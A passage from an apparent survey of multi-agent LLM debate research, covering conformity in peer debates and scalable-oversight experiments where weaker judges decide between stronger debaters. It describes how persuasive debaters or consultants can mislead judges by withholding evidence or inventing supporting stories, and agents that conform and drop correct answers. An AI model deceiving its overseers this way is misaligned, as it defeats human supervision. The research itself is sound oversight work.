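The results therefore don't show what debate would add for the strongest models on problems they still get wrong. Better models may follow a good argument more reliably, but they may also catch more of their own mistakes without a peer. A few results slightly favour debate, such as its 0.4-point lead in groups of three strong models. Llama 4 Scout also beat its own vote when it debated with three very different personas, by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% in everyday reasoning. Each of those comparisons used 100 questions, and Ferreira and colleagues describe evidence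 from a single model as an anecdote.

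## Transcript studies: how answers change during a debate

An accuracy score doesn't show how answers changed during a debate. If a debate corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten correct ones wrong, the score stays the same even though the agents affected one another. Transcript studies record each agent's answer in every round and try to explain the changes.

An agent may change its answer because a peer's argument, sound or faulty, persuades it, or because it conforms to its peers' answers. It may also change its answer without any influence from its peers, since a model can answer the same question differently when prompted again.

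### Telling persuasion, conformity and re-answering apart

The basic measurements are the two rates used in the correction threshold: how often wrong agents become right and how often right agents become wrong. Raw counts of these changes can mislead because a group with many right agents has more right answers to lose.

These rates don't explain why the agents changed. To find out, researchers vary what the agents read before they revise.

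| What the agent reads | Possible sources of a change |
|---|---|
| Only its own earlier answer | Re-answering |
| Its peers' answers without the reasoning | Re-answering or conformity |
| Its peers' full replies | Re-answering, conformity or persuasion |
| Replies about an unrelated question, as a placebo | Re-answering or the longer prompt |

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models changed their answers when they reconsidered alone, saw only their peers' answers, or saw their peers' full reasoning. GPT-4o changed 46.9% of its answers to MMLU-Pro questions when it saw only its peers' answers, but it also changed many when it reconsidered alone. Across two sets of questions, seeing the peers' answers raised the rate of change by only about 7 to 10 percentage points over reconsidering alone, and seeing their full reasoning added about 4 more.

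To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 MMLU-Pro answers that GPT-4o had kept when it reconsidered alone. In 29.3% of these cases, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. The rate on GPQA was almost the same.

Even this figure probably includes some changes that came only from answering again. On GPQA-Diamond, responses from three identical first-round calls disagreed in 22.4% of pairs, so an agent that kept its answer in one solo attempt might have changed it in another. Not every such switch is a mistake, either. If peers are usually right, their answers are evidence even without their reasoning, and seeing an unexpected number may lead an agent to find its own error.

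### When agents revise alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether agents need peers. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' replies. In the self-correction condition, it received the same kind of revision prompt with only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote among the ten agents.

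The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school math problems, and from MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and questions | One answer | Debate | Unrelated messages | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
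| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Agents that revised alone did better than debating agents in all six rows, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Without the comparison to agents revising alone, debate would look very successful on GSM-Hard, where it more than doubled the accuracy of a single Qwen answer. Some of that improvement may come from the prompts, because the first prompt limited agents to four lines and the revision prompt did not.

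The noise condition is even less favourable to debate. In five of the six rows, agents were more accurate after reading unrelated messages than after reading their peers' actual replies. The unrelated messages were coherent solutions to other problems and may have contained useful patterns of calculation, but the agents gained no measurable advantage from reading about the question they were answering.

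In the last round on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had the right answer lost it 70.0% of the time, but many of these losses may be due to replies being cut off rather than to peer pressure. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies on GSM-Hard to 350 tokens. When they tried that limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's debate replies contained no valid answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the right-to-wrong rate on MMLU-Hard was only 14.8%.

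Qwen's rates on MMLU-Hard were more typical. In the last round, 18.9% of its agents with wrong answers switched to right ones, and 12.9% of those with right answers switched to wrong ones. These rates put the correction threshold at about 59%, close to the agents' final average accuracy of 59.9%.

Debate can also make individual agents more accurate but their vote less accurate. On GSM-Hard, the average Qwen agent was right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after revising alone. Voting then added 7.0 points for the agents that had worked alone, but only 2.7 points for the debaters, because they shared more of their mistakes and the vote corrected fewer of them. Llama showed the same pattern. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, debate likewise left far more groups unanimous and wrong.

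It is harder to tell how much of this agreement is conformity. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard adopted the most common peer answer 85.5% of the time, and 95.4% of the time in a preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter version. But an agent may also reach the most common answer by working it out. On average, 81.7% of the Qwen agents gave the same answer when they had no contact, compared with 90.1% after debate. This difference of 8.4 percentage points is a better guide than the adoption rate to how much agreement the debate added.

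They also count a question as a failure of the vote if at least one agent had the right answer but the group chose a wrong one. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, at least one agent was right on 69.3% of questions, while the group was right on 45.0%. Since these questions have only four options, at least one of ten agents will often be right by luck, so the gap overstates how much knowledge the group failed to use.

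### Correct agents talked out of their answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied mixed groups, where one might expect a strong agent to correct weaker ones. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered and then revised their answers twice. The researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote on the last.

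Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU and rose in six on grade-school mathematics. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. The larger losses mostly occurred in groups that included Mistral, the weakest model. Accuracy on MMLU dropped from 40.0% to 28.0% in the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. The group with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points on all three tests, even though Mistral was outnumbered. But a group with one agent from each of the three models improved on MMLU, from 57.8% to 63.4%.

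Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to give it up when no peer shared it, and less likely as more peers agreed. Agents that had kept a right answer in the first revision also gave it up more often in the second.

Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence. That is plausible, but they did not include a comparison in which agents revised their answers alone. When only one agent gives the right answer, the question tends to be hard and the answer is sometimes a lucky guess, so the agent might well have dropped it even without a debate. The pattern also varied with the task and the model. On grade-school mathematics, Llama was much more likely to abandon right answers than GPT-4o-mini or Mistral.

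### Opinion questions and the effect of tone

Qian studied debates on 50 questions that have no correct answer, taken from surveys conducted in several countries. One question was whether people agree that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Since the agents can't converge on a verifiable solution, any change of answer must come from the exchange or from chance.

The agents debated in groups of two or three. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three versions of GPT-5.6, and others combined Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each agent first chose a survey option and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. On each later turn, it replied to one message from another agent, rated how much it agreed with that message, and stated its current choice and position. The other agents saw only the reply.

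Before each turn, the program gave the agent one of three instructions. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground, the hostile one was to test every position and not to agree without a substantive reason, and the neutral one did not specify a tone.

Tone strongly affected how much agreement the agents reported. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with 70.7% to 96.3% of messages under friendly instructions, but only 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Hostile instructions led to more disagreement in mixed pairs, where 43.7% of replies expressed qualified disagreement, than in pairs of Terra agents, where only 12.0% did and most replies moved to qualified agreement. Agents disagreed strongly in only 9 of 7,797 replies. A separate model read the replies without seeing the ratings or instructions and gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases, so the agents' text largely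 matched their reports.

The agents rarely changed their choices. They switched options on 4% to 5% of turns in two-agent debates, and 92.2% to 96.6% of their final choices matched their first ones.

One exchange on the university question shows how models can criticize each other's reasoning without changing their answers. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement. Under a hostile instruction, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but disputed two claims behind it: that everybody is suited to university, and that people have a basic right to attend. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its explanation, but kept its choice. The debate would look lively if measured by the number of critical remarks, even though it had no effect on the answers.

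Qian used token probabilities as a finer measure for the two open models. With only the question in its context, Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 45.9% to the option it later held. The probability rose to 93.0% once the model's own answer was in the context, and barely changed after that, even when a peer objected.

In a second probe, each model rated its own earlier paragraph from 1 to 7 after seeing either its peer's actual argument or neutral filler of about the same length. In exchanges where both agents leaned towards disagreement, the argument lowered Qwen's average rating of its reasons from 6.74 to 5.81, although Qwen kept its conclusion. Inkling's average rating fell only from 6.97 to 6.84.

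Qian privately told one agent in each mixed pair to argue against the other's central conclusion, to test whether the agents had met too little opposition. The share of the challenged agents' replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but these agents changed their choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention.

### Stubborn on opinions, pliable on facts

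Agents tend to keep their answers on opinion questions but drop right answers on factual ones, probably partly because of how firmly they held those answers before the debate. GPT-4o changed more than a third of its MMLU-Pro answers when it merely reconsidered them, so many of those answers were already unstable. After Qwen3.8-27B answered an opinion question, it gave its own option a probability above 90%.

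The opinion debates also began with more agreement. Even without an instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received. No agent faced more than two peers, while a dissenter in the debates by Bertalanič and Fortuna could face nine.

Agents changed their answers more often when a peer disagreed without being instructed to. Qian's figures imply that after such a reply, agents switched options roughly one time in five in pairs from the same model or family, and one time in nine in mixed pairs. Among agents that strongly agreed with the objection, nearly all switched in the GPT-5.6 pairs and about half in the mixed pairs, but these figures cover only 16 to 20 turns per type of pair. In one case, an agent switched because its peer explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, a reading the agent hadn't considered. Peers instructed to disagree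 may have had no such point to make.

Agents also have more reason to change their answers on factual questions than on opinion questions. Agreement among peers is evidence about the right answer to a calculation, and an agent can check its steps, but agreement on an opinion question only shows what other models tend to say.

The studies also used different models. Qian used recent models that reason before they answer, while the studies of factual questions mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or GPT-4o and its smaller version. None of these studies tested the same models on both kinds of question, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

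### Remedies and their measured effects

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy, but it has had little success. Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise a payoff they would receive for each correct answer. Agents that had the right answer switched to a wrong one about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Bertalanič and Fortuna already warned agents in the revision prompt that their peers "may be wrong", but the debaters did no better than agents working alone.

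Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, instead control who influences whom. After each round, a program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small network uses these measurements to select which agents may read which replies, and another network sets the randomness of each agent's next answer. The researchers trained both networks by rewarding correct final answers and left the debating models unchanged.

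The table compares ordinary debate with regulated debate for three copies of Qwen3-8B with different personas, using two measures of movement towards a majority. Harmful conformity is the share of minority agents with the right answer that switch to the majority's wrong answer. Useful correction is the share of minority agents with a wrong answer that switch to the majority's right answer.

| Questions | Harmful conformity | Useful correction | Final accuracy |
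|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
| ARC-C, school science | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

The combination matters because a rule that only made agents less likely to change their answers would reduce both kinds of switching. The rates for grade-school mathematics are probably based on few cases, because with agents this accurate, it seldom happens that one is right and the other two make the same error.

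Regulated debate also did better than a vote of 16 answers, averaging 72.3% against 66.6% on four sets of mathematics problems, and used less than half as many tokens. This is a stronger result than most debate methods achieve, but the networks had been trained on questions with known answers, and the vote had no such advantage. The networks help less on unfamiliar material. With GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, ordinary debate scored 72.0%, compared with 76.0% using networks trained on mathematics and 83.5% using networks trained on science questions.

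A physics question from the same paper illustrates the method. It concerns a Feynman diagram, a drawing that physicists use to calculate how particles interact. The diagram's estimated size, given in a note, contains the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$, and the question is how many loops the diagram has. Each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$, so there are three.

In round 1, Agent 1 answered three, while Agents 2 and 3 mistook the exponent for the number of loops and answered six. The program then hid the majority's replies from Agent 1, which worked out the factor for each loop and kept its answer. Agent 3 read both other agents' replies, wrote that neither had justified its count, and derived three itself. Agent 2 kept its answer of six for another round, then switched to three.

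The targeted messages that Bao and colleagues added to debate leave every agent in contact with all the others. They also shifted the balance between good and bad changes of answer. In ordinary debate on AIME, wrong agents became right at 0.85 times the rate at which right agents became wrong. With the targeted messages, the ratio was 1.96. Ordinary debate still raised average accuracy per agent from 23.1% for a single answer to 29.8%, despite the ratio below 1, because most agents were wrong at the start and there were many more answers to correct.

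Targeted messages require extra calls to the model, so Bao and colleagues tested two other uses for the same number of calls. Average accuracy per agent on AIME was 31.5% with general notes on the group's replies, 33.3% with agents' critiques of their own work, and 35.4% with targeted messages from peers. Self-criticism produced more than half of the targeted messages' improvement over ordinary debate on this test, but it did worse than ordinary debate on TruthfulQA, where targeted messages still helped. Averaged over three sets of questions, targeted messages were 2.6 points ahead of the notes and 3.2 points ahead of self-criticism. Each method started from its own first answers, so luck in round 1 may explain part of these gaps.

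Qian argues that agents with the same context rarely have anything new to tell one another, and proposes giving them different information or tools. That would help only if the agents shared what they know, and the agents choosing among four candidates mostly failed to do this.

### What a transcript can't show about a model's reasons

In the physics debate, Agent 2 explained its switch by citing the formula for the factor per loop. It had just read that formula for the first time in its peers' replies, but it had also just become the only agent still answering six. Either persuasion or conformity could explain the switch, and Agent 2's explanation can't show which, because the model generated it in the same way as any other text. Qian cites earlier research which found that such explanations can omit what influenced an answer and that models have limited ability to report on their own behaviour.

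Control conditions avoid this problem by comparing many debates, but they can't classify individual changes. Of the 2,436 answers that GPT-4o changed on MMLU-Pro after seeing its peers' answers, it also changed 55.1% when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. In any one of these cases, the peers may have made no difference, or they may have determined which new answer GPT-4o chose.

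Token probabilities don't reveal reasons either. They describe what a model is likely to write next in one context, and the 47-point rise after Qwen3.8-27B had stated its answer shows how strongly that context matters. Researchers also need access to the probabilities, so Qian could measure them only for the two open models.

Some studies ask another model to judge the quality of the discussion. Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rate whether each reply reasoned independently of the consensus, and targeted messages raised the scores. But the judge could see only the finished text, so an agent that copied its peers' answer and then wrote a convincing derivation for it could get the same score as one that had worked the answer out.

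## Experiments in which a weaker judge decides between two debaters

The judge in a two-sided debate sees only what the debaters chose to write, and a fluent argument for the wrong answer can look as good as a sound one. To measure how often judges decide correctly, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They usually take a question with one right and one wrong answer, give each of two strong debaters one answer to defend, and let a judge who lacks some knowledge or skill choose after a few rounds.

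Researchers compare the judge's accuracy in debate with two baselines. In the first, the judge sees the question and both answers but no arguments. In the second, called consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question the consultant. Researchers normally assign the consultant the right answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

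### Judges who can't read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put the judge at a disadvantage by withholding the text that the questions were about. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the texts were science-fiction stories of around 6,300 tokens. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, could read the whole story, but the judge could read only their arguments, which included short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

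Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden stories but replaced the human debaters with models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. To make each debater more persuasive, they chose every argument from 16 samples:

1. The debater writes 16 candidate arguments for its assigned answer.
2. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hasn't seen the story, reads each candidate next to a placeholder reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right.
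3. A program records the probability that this copy gives to the debater's answer, and enters the candidate with the highest probability into the debate.

This selection needs no answer key. It rewards arguments for being convincing, whichever side they support.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
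| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows, but some of the comparisons are rough. Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, by which time the group of debaters had changed. Khan and colleagues used a separate batch of questions to measure how well people did alone.

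Consultancy fails because, when a consultant produces no evidence against its own answer, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is withholding it. In 52% of the wrong consultancy decisions that Michael and colleagues examined, and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Debates often went wrong because the honest debater had overlooked good evidence (46% of errors in the first study and 67% in the second).

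If so, better debaters should make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. They rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with one sample, so it should win about 69% of their debates. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating, so judges were more accurate in debates between more persuasive models. In consultancy, extra persuasiveness made judges less accurate because it helped consultants who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones.

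This may explain why debate didn't help when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4. The GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted had already appeared. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. As a consultant, it left judges right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues had a related problem with models that conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so they used the most plausible wrong answer for each story. Judges can seem accurate when a debater concedes, but that doesn't show that debate would expose a debater determined to deceive them.

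Michael and colleagues also measured whether the judges' effort paid off. Each judge ended with a probability $p$ for the right answer and received the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there gets −1. Human debates earned an average of −0.89, but the other three conditions earned between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those conditions chose the right answer at least 74% of the time and would still have scored better by admitting ignorance at once, because they paid for extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong.

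### Why a hidden text favours debate

A judge who hasn't read the story starts out knowing almost nothing about it, so any relevant passage helps. The debaters help this judge by finding passages in a long text and by exposing errors in each other's reasoning. A judge who already had all the evidence would benefit only from having the errors exposed.

Khan and colleagues separated the effect of arguments from the effect of quotations by changing what debaters could send to a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, since a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story that supported it. Accuracy rose well above the normal level when they could quote but not argue. On balance, the arguments helped the wrong side, and the verified quotations accounted for much of the judge's accuracy.

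Debate is a poor substitute for reading the source when the judge can do so. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the story, so debate recovered roughly 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it.

Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate without hidden information. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than a single model on nine of ten question sets. Debates between GPT-4 debaters also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on general knowledge questions. These failures were one reason they recommended hidden texts for testing debate, so their main result comes from a setting where they already expected debate to work.

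Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a broader test on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and it and three weaker models judged. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Against the judge alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No hidden information |
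|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Better | Worse |

The right-hand column covers the text-only tasks. On questions about images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly. More persuasive debaters again led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than on QuALITY. Choosing the best of four arguments made the debaters more persuasive without making the judge noticeably more accurate.

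### Letting the models choose a side

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when half of the consultants have to defend an answer they might not have chosen. A more realistic version lets the consultant choose which answer to defend. If the consultant picks the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 90% of the time but catches none of the consultant's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues similarly found that when the consultant chose its own answer, judges believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. They also tested debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have chosen and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected far more of the first debater's wrong choices than they did with the consultant, but also more of its right ones. Their overall accuracy was about the same as with the consultant on tasks without hidden information, and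 lower on tasks with a hidden article. Debate may still be the better source of training rewards, since the judge approves fewer of the model's mistakes.

In the experiments that Elasky and colleagues reported in May 2026, one debater, the proposer, defended a solution, and the other, the critic, could either agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with solutions that a program can check. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

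Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything. Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the programming problems, so such a judge would be right 73.7% of the time without reading anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

separately for correct and incorrect solutions, and averaged the two. For incorrect solutions, precision $P$ is the share of rejected solutions that are really wrong, and recall $R$ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. A judge who approves everything scores about 85% on correct solutions and 0% on incorrect ones, for an average of 42%.

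| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |

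The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. Debate's gain in the first row drops to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy improves. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Adding a second consultant, which doubles consultancy's computation, didn't eliminate debate's advantage on the programming problems.

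Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the first critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Similarly, in earlier work, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two. A developer who wants a verdict on one answer can therefore skip the later rounds, although these might still be useful for training.

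Elasky and colleagues also ran pilot debates on math problems graded by final answer. They concluded that a natural next test would be grading solutions against a rubric, which would assess more than the final answer.

### Judges who already hold a belief

Unlike the judges in the QuALITY experiments, who had no opinion about the stories, people often come to a real dispute with a view already formed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate between two AI advisers improved the judges' accuracy by 4% to 10% more than consultancy did.

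Debate helped judges most when their existing beliefs already leaned towards the evidence. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges who had started out wrong improved by 4.7%. AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, asked judges for their answer before and after the debate. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also misjudge a claim about US policy towards such aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued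 for opposing claims over three turns of up to 100 words each.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is barely distinguishable from guessing, since it represents 53 right answers from 92 people and has a margin of error of about 10 points. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

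AI judges without any assigned belief started far higher, because they probably knew many of the facts from their training.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The title's contrast between people and AI models is therefore about how much they improved, not how well they judged. After the debate, every AI judge in the table except Gemma was more accurate than the people.

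The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had received: its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its assigned errors, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to compare with human stubbornness, because the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

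### Panels of judges

Khan and colleagues pooled the human judgments they had collected for each question and treated them as votes. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They couldn't tell whether the extra judges mainly corrected one another's mistakes or made up for weak performances by the honest debater.

The October 2026 study also got its best human results by combining judges' votes. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and a simple majority reached 62.5%. Individual judges in the pooled data were already right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Voting adds less when the judges are only slightly better than chance.

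Discussing the question did not clearly improve participants' accuracy. After the debate, some participants discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

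Panels of identical AI judges did worse when they had to agree. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with true beliefs and some with false ones, fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during a discussion that required consensus. In these discussions, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When consensus wasn't required, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%. This resembles the conformity in peer debates. Minority judges gave up a right answer more often (25.8% of cases) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%).

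The accuracy of a panel of seven judges drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while the accuracy of a panel of seven copies of one model fell slightly. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any of the rules they tested.

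### Whether debaters have to be opponents

The rivalry that Irving and colleagues rely on to expose errors may also lead debaters to mislead the judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cooperation works better. Two models examined a response by GPT-4, and a judge decided whether it contained an error. In the competitive version, the debaters defended opposite verdicts. In the collaborative version, each tried to supply points the other had missed, checked its own claims for possible failures, stated its confidence and supported its claims with verified quotations.

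Chen and colleagues scored the verdicts with

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

which gives more weight to recall, the share of faulty responses that the judge catches, than to precision, the share of warnings that are justified. The table shows averages over ten runs. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge, and "peer debate" follows Du and colleagues' procedure.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Peer debate | Collaborative |
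|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0% | 62.1% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 71.0% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0% | 42.9% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3% | 60.8% | 77.2% | 79.8% |

Competition did much worse than a single model, and collaboration did slightly better except when GPT-4o-mini was paired with the much weaker Mistral Small. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation, because independent votes from both models levelled off at about 82%, even with 28 calls.

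In the competitive transcripts, debaters misread the task's requirements, made overconfident claims and steered the discussion towards side issues. One debater defended a faulty mathematics problem by insisting that a cost the task required was unnecessary. Replacing the judge changed the average score by almost 23 points with competition, compared with 0.03 points with collaboration.

The scoring favours collaboration, however. In one run on the mathematics task, the F1 and F2 scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama imply that the collaborative version caught every faulty response, but that about 36% of its warnings were false alarms. They also imply that the competitive version's warnings were about as reliable, with 33% being false alarms, but that it gave far fewer of them and caught only 64% of the faulty responses. A judge who flagged every response would also catch every error and get a high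 F2 score, which would be 83% if half of the responses were faulty.

Chen and colleagues also prove that when two dishonest debaters compete, the judge's best strategy is to ignore the debate and rely on the agents' initial reasoning. This result depends on the debaters' messages carrying no reliable information, so it doesn't cover debates in which they must commit to claims the judge can check, as in the prime-counting example.

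The experiment shows that a model can find errors in another model's work without being assigned to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues' experiments support this, since their critics were free to agree and still helped three judges. But every model in the collaborative debates had been told to help, and none was known to have a reason to deceive the judge. Opposition matters most when a model wants to mislead the judge, because such a model can ignore an instruction to cooperate. These experiments didn't test that case.

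### What predicts whether debate helps

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why three judges benefited and two didn't. The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge doesn't explain it. On the programming problems, the debater led the judge by 8.5 points in the pair that benefited, and by 8.7 and 13.2 points in the two that didn't. All of the debaters were also better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

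Two other measurements did. The first was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. In the pairs that benefited, the critic clearly could. In the other two pairs, the critic scored slightly below the judge for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points above it for the smaller Qwen models.

The second was whether the judge checked the critic's claims. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input or just repeat the objection. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had checked the claims itself. In full debates, the judges that benefited checked at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancies but only 31% in debates, and the Qwen3-4B judge checked 61–67% of the time in the two forms of consultancy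 but 25–53% in the two forms of debate.

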